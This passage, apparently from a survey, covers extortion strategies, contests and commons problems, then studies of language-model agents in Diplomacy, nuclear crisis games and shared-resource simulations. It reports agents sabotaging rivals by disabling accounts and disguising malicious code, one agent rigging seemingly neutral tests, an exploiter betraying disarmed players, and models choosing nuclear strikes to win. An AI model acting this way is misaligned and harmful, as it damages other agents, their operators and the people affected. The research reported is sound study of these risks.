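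The partner can still choose how much both players get. If it always defects, both average 1 point per round. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and averages 3.73 points, while the partner averages 1.91. Under mutual cooperation, each would get 3. Extortion therefore lowers their combined score from 6 to 5.64, and most of what the partner loses goes to the extortioner.

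A higher factor raises the extortioner's score, but never above 4.33, and lowers the partner's score towards 1. The partner then has little reason to cooperate.

Whether the partner gives in also depends on its own rivalry weight, λ. For each point the partner gains above 1, the extortioner gains three, so giving in raises the partner's relative payoff only if λ is below 1/3. A partner with a higher λ would rather defect and keep both at 1. Rivalry therefore protects an agent from extortion, even though it undermines cooperation between equals.

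An agent with λ = 0 may also refuse if it expects the extortioner to back down. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might change its strategy. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch", the agent only hurts itself by refusing.

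### Extortioners, generous players and rivals in a population

Two extortioners can't each get a surplus three times as large as the other's unless both surpluses are zero, so each averages 1 point. Two tit-for-tat players each average 3 points. As more players copy a successful extortioner, it meets other extortioners more often and its score falls.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players copied successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. Extortioners did well only in very small populations, up to about ten players at the payoffs used in the simulations, which fits Schaffer's argument about firms. In larger populations extortioners didn't last, but they could help cooperation get started. In a population of defectors, extortioners earn as much as everyone else, so they can spread by chance, and more cooperative strategies can then replace them.

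Extortion lasts longer when the two sides belong to separate populations, as buyers and sellers do, because extortioners then never meet each other. In simulations of hosts and the microbes living in them, Hilbe and colleagues found that the side that adapted more slowly could become the extortioner. With one set of parameters, slowly adapting hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. Adapting faster helped the microbes at first, but their best response to a host that was slow to change was to cooperate.

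*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) studies strategies that use the same kind of control for the opposite purpose. When scores fall below the 3 points each player gets for mutual cooperation, a generous player accepts the larger share of the shortfall. With a factor of 2, it falls short by twice as much as its partner, so if the partner averages 2.5, the generous player averages 2. A generous player never outscores its partner, but two generous players get the full 3 points each.

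Generosity has to be limited, or defectors will exploit it. Stewart and Plotkin derived the limit for populations under weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly affect which strategies players copy. In a population of 100, a generous strategy of this kind can resist every possible replacement only if its own shortfall is no more than about twice its partner's. In their simulations, populations of 100 extortioners evolved towards generosity when players could choose among strategies that control scores in this way. In further simulations that allowed any strategy with a memory of one round, all but very small populations spent far more time near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict.

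In an earlier tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, a generous strategy scored highly but won few matches, while an extortionate one won many matches but scored poorly. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the paper he wrote with Press, Dyson concluded that the best strategy for the outcome was the worst for evolution. That would follow if evolution rewarded match wins. In the later simulations, however, players copied strategies according to their payoffs against the whole population, which favoured generosity in all but the smallest populations.

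*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) classifies most of the classic strategies as either partners or rivals. Partners are generous and achieve mutual cooperation, while rivals never let the other player do better than they do. Partners do well in large populations and rivals do well in head-to-head matches, which fits the difference between winning on total score and winning on margin. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) defines partners more strictly, as strategies that are never the first to defect and can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium, so the best reply to such a partner is to cooperate fully.

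Murase and Baek searched exhaustively and found strategies that cooperate as partners do but never let the other player come out ahead. One of these performed very well in their evolutionary simulations under a wide range of conditions. Such a strategy would suit an agent that only wants to avoid falling behind, but not one that wants a lead.

### What people do when finishing ahead pays

A bonus for finishing ahead can lead people to try extortion, though their partners don't always give in. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. Some pairs had no bonus. In other pairs, one or both players were eligible for an extra €10 for finishing at least 10% ahead of the other.

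| | Cooperation rate | Rounds in which both defected | Average earnings per player over 49 rounds, without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 55% | 24% | €11.32 |
| One player could win the bonus | 35% | 46% | €9.26 |
| Either player could win the bonus | 35% | 45% | €9.31 |

The €10 bonus that Becks and Milinski offered was nearly as much as a player could expect to earn from the game, so it isn't surprising that people competed for it. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game than generous players in the pairs without a bonus, and came out ahead only with the bonus included. The extortioners didn't become more cooperative, even though their partners often defected in protest.

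The drop in cooperation is better supported than the claim that the winners used extortion. Becks and Milinski looked for extortioners among players who had won the bonus, so these players would have been ahead whatever strategy they used. Where either player could win the bonus, the pattern also didn't meet the strict definition of extortion.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a machine. More than half of the extortioners averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. This fits Press and Dyson's argument that refusing extortion is pointless if the extortioner won't change. People may punish another person in the hope of changing their behaviour, but they have less reason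 to punish a program.

### Spending to win a prize

Agents in repeated games earn something in every round, but when only one contestant can win a prize, the others lose whatever they spent trying to win it. In the standard Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, *n* contestants compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two contestants that spend 10 and 30 have chances of 25% and 75%.

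If the total spending is X and a contestant spends *x* of it, its expected payoff is V*x*/X − *x*. Spending one more unit raises its expected winnings by V(X − *x*)/X², so it keeps spending until this equals 1. In equilibrium everyone spends the same amount, which means that X = *nx*, and solving for *x* gives

spending per contestant = V(*n* − 1)/*n*²

total spending = V(*n* − 1)/*n*

With a prize of 100, two contestants spend 25 each, or 50 together. Ten contestants spend 9 each, or 90 together. Each of the ten has a 10% chance of winning 100, so its expected gain after spending 9 is only 1.

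The contest is a social dilemma. If the two contestants agreed to spend 1 each instead of 25, each would still have a 50% chance of winning, and its expected gain would rise from 25 to 49. But either could then greatly improve its chances by spending a little more.

Rivalry makes this worse. If each contestant maximises its relative payoff, winning is worth more because it also keeps the prize from the others, and total spending rises to V(*n* − 1 + λ)/*n*. At λ = 1, total spending is the full 100, whether there are two contestants or ten. That is double what two contestants would spend without rivalry, but only a ninth more than ten would.

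A prize that always goes to the biggest spender can be just as wasteful without any rivalry. Suppose the prize is worth 100. If one contestant spends 40, another can win by spending 41, so no fixed amount is safe. With two contestants, there is an equilibrium in which each spends a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A contestant that spends 40 then wins 40% of the time, so its expected winnings are also 40. Each contestant spends 50 on average, so their combined spending equals, on average, the full value of the prize.

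How much of this is waste depends on what the money buys and who counts as part of the group. If two firms spend 25 each on lobbying for a contract, they lose 50 together and may produce nothing of value. If they spend it on research that benefits customers, the combined welfare of firms and customers could rise even though the firms do worse. Contestants might also spend the money on sabotage, which can improve their own chances while making the whole group poorer.

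### Gambling for first place

A first prize also changes how much risk an agent should take. Suppose a rival is certain to finish with 10. The agent can choose a sure 9 or a gamble with a 40% chance of 12 and a 60% chance of nothing.

| What the agent wants | Sure 9 | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected total | 9 | 4.8 | Sure 9 |
| Highest expected margin over the rival | −1 | −5.2 | Sure 9 |
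| Best chance of finishing first | 0% | 40% | Gamble |

Suppose an agent can take a sure 9 and lose to a rival's 10, or gamble on winning and risk ending with 0. If it cares about its margin, it takes the 9, because it would rather lose by 1 than risk losing by 10. If only first place counts, both losses are equally bad and gambling is its only chance to win, so it gambles even though this roughly halves its expected total.

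Most real contestants care about both the prize and their own payoff. If the agent always keeps its payoff and also gets a prize for finishing first, the gamble is worth 4.8 plus 40% of the prize. It beats the sure 9 when the prize is worth more than 10.5.

A contestant can have reason to gamble even when it isn't behind. Suppose ten contestants each choose between a sure 10 and the same gamble, only first place counts, and a random draw breaks ties. If all of them play safe, each has a 10% chance of winning, but one that switches to the gamble raises its chance to 40%. If the other nine gamble, a contestant that plays safe wins only when all nine fail, which happens about 1% of the time. Gambling gives each contestant a better chance whatever the others do, so all of them gamble. Each then has the same 10% chance of winning as if all had played safe, but the group's expected total falls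 from 100 to 48.

The organiser could prevent this by changing the win condition. If every contestant that finishes with at least 8 gets an equal prize, playing safe always wins, while gambling wins only 40% of the time. A survival threshold can have the same effect, as long as the safe choice is enough to meet it. If the threshold were 11, even a cautious agent would have to gamble to survive.

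## Strategy games in which AI agents are told to win

Language models also play differently when the win condition changes. The clearest example comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players each control an early 20th-century European power. They exchange private messages, then move military units to capture supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. Players often cooperate for a while, but alliances tend to end in betrayal because only one player can win unless they agree to a draw.

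### Diplomacy without a winner

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) keeps the board and moves of Diplomacy but changes the scoring. The game lasts a fixed number of years, and at the end of each year every player receives welfare points equal to its number of supply centres minus its number of military units. Each player tries to collect as many points as it can. A player with six centres and six units gets no points that year. If it disbands four units, it gets four points, but its neighbours may find its centres easier to capture. Standard Diplomacy is zero-sum, but in this version all seven players can gain by disarming together.

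Mukobi and colleagues proved that disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium on a simplified board with at least six players. In this equilibrium, each player takes one neutral centre, disarms, and joins in retaliating against anyone who rearms. The earlier the players disarm, the more points they all get. The proof fails if they disarm two years before the final year, because a cheater then has time to attack but the others don't have time to retaliate.

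Mukobi and colleagues measured the seven players' collective welfare using Nash welfare. They multiplied the players' average yearly points together and took the seventh root, which puts the result on the same scale as one player's points. If six players average 4 points and the seventh gets none, the ordinary average is 3.4 but the Nash figure is zero. A high score therefore means that every player got some points.

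In each test, copies of one model took all seven seats. The prompt described the model as an expert Diplomacy AI and gave it the rules. Over five ten-year games per model, GPT-4 scored highest, and Claude 2.0 also did better than players that moved at random, but many of the other models didn't. The players captured far fewer centres from one another than in standard Diplomacy. This is much better evidence of the scoring rule's effect than of a cooperative nature in the models, since under the new rule disarming together was also a good way for a player to raise its own score.

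The GPT-4 players' disarmament was easy to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that played like GPT-4 until the others had ten units or fewer, or three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained by reinforcement learning to play standard Diplomacy and used it to seize centres. Once it had more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it disarmed and collected points. A single exploiter earned more than it would have by cooperating. When all seven players were exploiters, Nash welfare was lower than when all seven were ordinary GPT-4 players.

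The victims failed to defend their centres and kept attributing peaceful motives to an exploiter long after it had attacked. Mukobi and colleagues ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the result shows that an agent can gain from conquest even when the rules reward only its own total, not its lead over others. The exploiter took centres because each was worth a point a year and nobody punished it for taking them.

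Mukobi and colleagues also asked language models to act as exploiters and found them much worse at it than the trained program. But these models date from 2023, and their trusting play is a poor guide to how current models behave. Newer models have been far more willing to attack, as the nuclear simulations below show.

### Told to score, selected to outscore

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which, unlike in the welfare game, the instruction didn't quite match the scoring rule. The prompt told each model to maximise its total score, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as in the earlier examples. But a model's survival depended on how its average score per move compared with those of the other strategies.

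Most of the tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic programs, such as tit for tat, and two copies each of a Google and an OpenAI model. Every agent played every other. Strategies that had scored above average could then gain copies at the expense of those below it, and the new population played again, for five phases in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match would end after each round. These are the results for the more capable pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini:

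| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT's cooperation rate | Copies of Gemini in the last phase | Copies of GPT in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

Gemini's play fits the earlier calculation that, at λ = 0, retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. It mostly cooperated when that chance was 90% or 75%, and almost never when it was 25%. GPT-4o mini instead cooperated more as the chance fell. In one explanation of a move, it mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end but still chose to cooperate because this might build trust.

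Gemini won, but the population it left scored low. In the last phase, the only other survivors were eight copies of a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting. Nearly every match must therefore have been mutual defection, which scores a third as much as mutual cooperation.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies could easily be due to chance. The collapse in the 75% tournament is too large to dismiss as chance, but it comes from small models that are now old.

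Ruthlessness mattered much less when language models mostly faced one another. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran another tournament, in which matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, adding Claude 3 Haiku and removing all but two of the programs. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Each started with four copies, and Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT with three. Gemini was the least forgiving, returning to cooperation only 9% of the time after a partner had exploited it. But Claude forgave more often than GPT (63% of the time against 47%) and still finished ahead of it, so forgiveness alone didn't decide the order. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, also describe a simulation in which agents began as zero-sum competitors and gradually learned to cooperate.

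Copies of the same model can also fail together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives this as an example of how agents with the same model and similar instructions tend to act alike. It doesn't report the prompt, the model or the number of runs, so we can't tell how often this happens.

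This failure is odd because two agents that always make the same move can't exploit each other. They get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so these agents would have done well by acting alike if they had all settled on cooperation.

### Winning territory in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used a win condition that left nothing to share. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

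Territory shifted towards the side that chose the more aggressive action, and it shifted further when the gap in aggression was wider. A side won outright if the balance reached 5 in its favour. Otherwise, the side with more territory won when time ran out. Deaths didn't count towards the result, and Payne reported wins and levels of escalation but no measure of welfare.

The prompts gave each leader a crisis and its stakes instead of a single instruction to win. In nine games the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the records were:

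| | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. Without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 17% of its games. With one, it did so in all of them. (The higher levels include some threats as well as strikes.)

In one game, a deadline gave GPT-5.2 a reason to launch a nuclear strike. It was competing with Claude for mineral rights, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that it would certainly lose without a nuclear strike because it would have no later turn in which to recover, so it chose a limited strike and won. This is the same logic as gambling for first place. The deadline also meant that Claude could not retaliate.

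But we can't tell from Payne's games how much of the change came from the deadline, because the scenarios with deadlines also told different stories, including a plot to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two, though he thinks the deadline explains most of the change. The wording clearly could have mattered. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, when Gemini played a scenario in which it was told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents then raised to the maximum.

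No model in any game chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when it was losing, which alarmed Payne. The win condition probably explains some of this. A side lost territory and got nothing in return if it backed down while its rival escalated. A leader that surrendered early to save lives would have had the same result as one that lost after a nuclear exchange.

Models seem to be more restrained when they have nothing to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by experts, with no score and no correct answer. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. No model chose actual use in more than 1.9% of its answers. In Payne's simulation, by contrast, at least one side made nuclear threats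 or preparations in every game.

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whether something happened at any point in a long game, and GPT-5.2 was the only model in both studies. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Given that inconsistency, some of Payne's results could have gone the other way, since each pair of models played only six games.

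### Are the models only playing a game?

An obvious objection to all of these experiments is that the models were only trying to win, as they had been told to. Few people would call a poker player dishonest for bluffing, and capturing a supply centre is a legal move in Diplomacy. Some of the models' reasoning supports this objection. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified a threat against its opponent's cities by citing its "role as aggressor" and an "instruction" that the opportunity might not come again. It sounds as if Claude was playing an assigned role rather than showing what it would do with real weapons.

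The usual reply is that models may not reliably tell games from real tasks. An Anthropic experiment is relevant here because nothing in it looked like a game. Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed, and no prompt mentioned rivals or winning. But the software could end up in only one language, so at most one copy could finish its task as instructed.

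Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Across 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, while in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never resolved.

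In several runs, Mythos 5 agents invented their own win condition. They agreed to test which programming language ran the software fastest, and the losers gave up their original instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust.

This experiment doesn't show that models confuse games with real work. An agent could know that a task was real and still sabotage a rival to complete it. The agents might also have suspected a test, although one copy of Claude Mythos Preview considered locking the others out and worried about harming "real colleagues". None of these experiments tested for this confusion directly by giving models the same task twice, presented once as a game and once as real work.

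But even if models attack in games only because the rules reward it, a company can give a model the same kind of goal in real work by telling it to beat a competitor. And Anthropic's agents turned on one another without anyone telling them to win.

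## AI agents drawing on a shared, limited resource

Agents can also hurt one another without attacking, by taking what they want from a shared supply. The fishery example in the section on relative payoffs involved a single decision about how many boats to send. But fish stocks grow back, so what the agents take this month also affects how much they can take next month.

### How a renewable resource collapses

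Suppose five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they take their catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it never recovers.

The agents can take half of the stock each month without shrinking it. When the lake is full, this threshold is 50 tonnes, or 10 each. Suppose each agent tries to take 12 instead:

| Month | Stock at the start | Catch | Fish left | Stock after regrowth |
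|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 32 tonnes, but would have had 120 by the end of the year if it had taken 10 a month. The decline speeds up because the amount the agents can safely take falls along with the stock. A catch of 60 tonnes is 10 too much in the first month but 20 too much in the second, when they can safely take only 40.

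Even an agent that understands all this can be tempted to overfish. Suppose one agent takes 20 tonnes in the first month while the others take 10 each. The stock drops to 80 tonnes, and the group can restore it by taking only 6 tonnes each in the second month. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 26 tonnes instead of 20, while each of the others gets 16. The group as a whole loses 10 tonnes. If all five agents had taken 20 tonnes in the first month, they would have emptied the lake.

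A lake's fish stock can collapse because the agents pursue only their own catch, but also because they fail to predict how their catches will affect the stock. Copies of the same model may also do badly because they all make the same choice when the group would do better if their choices varied. The cause matters because teaching an agent to forecast better won't help if it already predicts the consequences and overfishes anyway.

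### GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, simulated this lake in a program called GovSim. They added two scenarios with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a shared pasture and one about factories polluting a river. Five copies of a language model chose their catches privately and at the same time, then saw what each had taken and discussed it. The instructions explained the rules without encouraging greed or cooperation. A run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months.

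Each model had 15 runs, five in each scenario. GPT-4o succeeded in 53% of them, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the other models never succeeded. Several emptied the resource in the first month, leaving each agent with an average of 20 units out of a possible 120.

Exhausting the resource is terrible even for a selfish agent, but selfish agents can still do it, so we can't identify the cause from survival rates alone. Piatti and colleagues blamed poor forecasting. They tested the models separately and found that those better at working out the sustainable catch while estimating what others would take kept the resource going for longer. Scores on this test accounted for 82% of the variation in survival time between models. But stronger models tend to be better at many things, so this doesn't prove that better forecasting made the resource last longer.

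Piatti and colleagues also tried an idea from moral psychology, judging an action by asking, "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource lasted 4 months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. The warning didn't change the agents' assigned goals, so selfishness can't have been the whole problem. However, it also told the agents the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have had to calculate. The improvement could have come from the moral question, the help with arithmetic, or having a number that everyone could settle on.

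Talking also helped the agents limit overuse. When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four best models, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level.

In GovSim's closest test of a selfish objective, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare (a rivalry weight λ of 0). The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total fell from 66 units to 35. But the newcomer also knew nothing about the earlier months, so it may have overfished partly out of ignorance. In one run, it took a large catch at first and then cut back after the others talked to it.

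### Newer models and a shared energy reserve

Those models are now old. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3) on a similar problem. Four copies of the same model each managed an electricity user with solar-like daytime surpluses, its own battery and access to a shared reserve. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own service running throughout the run and a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily could reduce future capacity for the whole group. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's withdrawals.

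After using its own supply, each agent still needed 2.75 kWh a night, or 11 kWh for all four. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and regrew fastest when it was half full. In the harshest setting, it regained about 9.2 kWh a round at 30 kWh but only 5.1 at 10 kWh. If the group kept drawing 11 kWh a round, the reserve would shrink by about 2 kWh a round at first and by about 6 later. The agents could prevent this by switching off flexible demand, contributing some of their daytime surplus, or drawing less and buying power from the grid.

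Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only how fast the reserve regrew, with ten runs of 24 rounds for each model and setting. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average, where 0 means that it never fell below that level and 1 would mean that it was always empty. (The measure adjusts for wear, which lowers the reserve's capacity.)

| Fastest possible regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
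|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The agents preserved the reserve as long as it could regrow as fast as they needed power. Once it couldn't, they kept drawing too much. In the harshest setting, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. After the reserve fell short, the agents themselves had to buy power from the grid, and they bought more than 90% of that power in the second half of the run.

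To check whether the users could have avoided this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated the single policy a social planner would choose for all four to maximise their combined service, now and later. With a weight δ of 0.95 on the next round, this policy kept the reserve at least half full, even in the harshest setting.

They then replaced the planner with four users who each maximised only their own service. At δ = 0.95, where a user gives half weight to service about 14 rounds away, these selfish users preserved the reserve too. At δ = 0.90, where a user gives half weight to service about 7 rounds away, they depleted it about as badly as the Grok agents had, with a score of 0.582 against Grok's 0.576.

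Selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion, since selfish users who cared enough about later rounds would have avoided it. The AI agents behaved as if they were selfish and impatient. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrew or failed to coordinate. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's score from 0.455 to 0.102 but didn't help the other two models, so poor planning may contribute more to the problem in some models than in others.

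The result for selfish users is also less certain than the one for the planner. The calculation covered only simple policies, such as always contributing the same fraction of the surplus, and produced an approximate equilibrium. A selfish user with a more sophisticated policy might have profited by exploiting the others.

### Capacity that nobody uses

Copies of a model can also waste a resource by using too little of it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to run on either of two servers. Server A had broken down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable.

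In the main test, nine agents had unfinished jobs and one last chance to submit them. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. The agents saw a record showing that A had just processed a job, so they knew it was working again. If seven had chosen A and two had chosen B, they would have completed eight jobs. But with four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, so they completed about six jobs and left B idle. Agents running the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, used both servers but sent too many jobs to B and completed 4.88 on average.

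Greed doesn't explain why all nine agents chose A, because they would have done better by pursuing their own interests more carefully. Each agent had instructions to complete only its own job, and if the other eight choose A, an agent has a six-in-nine chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B. Selfish agents that knew the capacities and the number of jobs would each choose A with a probability of 0.81 in equilibrium, and together they would complete 7.29 jobs on average. That is close to 7.40, the best average possible when all agents choose independently with the same probability.

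The agents hadn't known that nine of them remained, but when Ezaki and colleagues told two of the models this, the crowding persisted. They then tested whether the agents crowded because they all saw the same thing. They added a random number to each agent's prompt without explaining its purpose. In some groups, all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Both conditions used the same numbers overall and differed only in how those numbers were distributed among the agents.

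| Average jobs completed, out of 8 | No number | Same number within the group | Different numbers within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol and Gemini chose A almost equally often whether a group's numbers were the same or different, but when the numbers differed, agents in the same group no longer tended to make the same choice. This experiment isolates a cause more cleanly than the others here, though the numbers made little or no difference to Luna and Haiku.

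Agents making the same choice isn't always a problem. When Ezaki and colleagues left only six jobs unfinished, or gave the agents a second round, A could handle all the jobs and the crowding did no harm. The record of A's success also greatly helped Sol, which completed only 2.12 jobs without it.

Anthropic found more extreme crowding when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

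Anthropic again attributes this to agents acting alike. But an agent that cares only about its own jobs has a reason to ask more often than the others, so a group of very different selfish agents might have flooded the system too. The figures also don't show how many jobs the system could have handled without the flood, so we can't say how much capacity the agents wasted.

### When diversity and learning help

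Using different models and letting them learn from experience could reduce the crowding that can occur when agents are identical. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that whether this works depends on how scarce the resource is.

In Johnson's game, seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource that has room for only some of them. If too many try, the system overloads. An agent scores a point for using the resource when there is room or for staying away when there isn't, and loses a point otherwise. In most versions, agents use very small language models to predict demand from recent rounds. Each agent has a setting for how far it follows its model's prediction or goes against it, and agents that learn can adjust it. In the simplest version, each agent decides at random, with the odds set so that the expected number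 of users equals the capacity.

When there was room for less than about half of the agents, the coin-flippers overloaded the system least, and identical agents that learned overloaded it most because they could all make the same choice at once. But when there was room for more than about 60%, diverse agents that learned brought overload close to zero. Johnson gives the example of seven electric cars that share charging stations. He recommends giving every car the same cheap software if there are two stations, and different models that learn if there are five.

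This happens because learning sorts diverse agents into opposing groups. When agents could also sense and join groups, they typically formed two groups of three, with one agent on its own. Three cars that arrive together overload two stations but not five. Allowing agents to form groups reduced overload when the resource was scarce, because it kept larger herds from forming, but generally increased overload when the resource was plentiful. Johnson found the same crossover near half capacity with 11 and 15 agents.

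The coin-flippers had an unfair advantage, though, because Johnson set their odds using the capacity and the number of agents, and the other agents had neither figure. Part of the coin-flippers' success under scarcity may therefore come from this information rather than from their simplicity. Even with it, they would overload the system 32% of the time with two stations and 36% with five.

Collective welfare can also suffer when overload is low, because capacity goes unused. In the version with groups, an average of only three or four agents tried to use the resource even when there was room for more. Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. When there was room for just one agent, those that tended to follow their model's prediction won 84% of rounds, although the system overloaded 92% of the time. But an agent wins an overloaded round by staying away,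 so these agents won mostly by avoiding the overload rather than by getting the resource.

The paper's title also claims more than the experiment tested. Johnson varied the models' diversity and a simple form of learning, but not their intelligence, and the models had at most 410 million parameters. He cites work by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than smaller models in the same game, which would be more direct evidence for the title's claim.

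### Quotas, leaders and sanctions

Human communities often protect shared resources by making rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let AI agents do the same in a simulated fishery based on GovSim. Eight models took part, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. The agents could write laws as short computer programs that limited catches, imposed fines, moved savings between agents or expelled a member. If a majority voted for a law, the simulation enforced it in every later round, even on agents that had voted against it.

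Each of the five agents needed 7 units a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. Rehm ran each setting 40 times and measured how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving.

| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch, against a need of 35 | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
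| Falls to 56 | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there was enough for everyone, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. Laws made almost no difference under scarcity. It is hard to tell from the 52.5% whether models have improved since GovSim, because the rules differ and a run here could fail through starvation even if the fish survived.

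In the harshest setting, fishing alone couldn't feed five agents. Rehm tried two changes, and each raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 successes. When the agents were given more time to reason, every success involved expelling members. When they instead started with a shared treasury of 100 units, all five agents survived to the end in ten of the 11 successes. The two changes have the same success rate only because Rehm's measure doesn't count expulsion as starvation. If collective welfare includes the expelled agents, the treasury was clearly better.

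The agents were much more willing to limit catches than to expel a member. They passed 35% of proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of expulsion proposals when a preview showed who would be expelled. When Rehm replayed votes on one expulsion law, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named the member to be expelled and 55% of the time if the expulsion would happen only in a later round.

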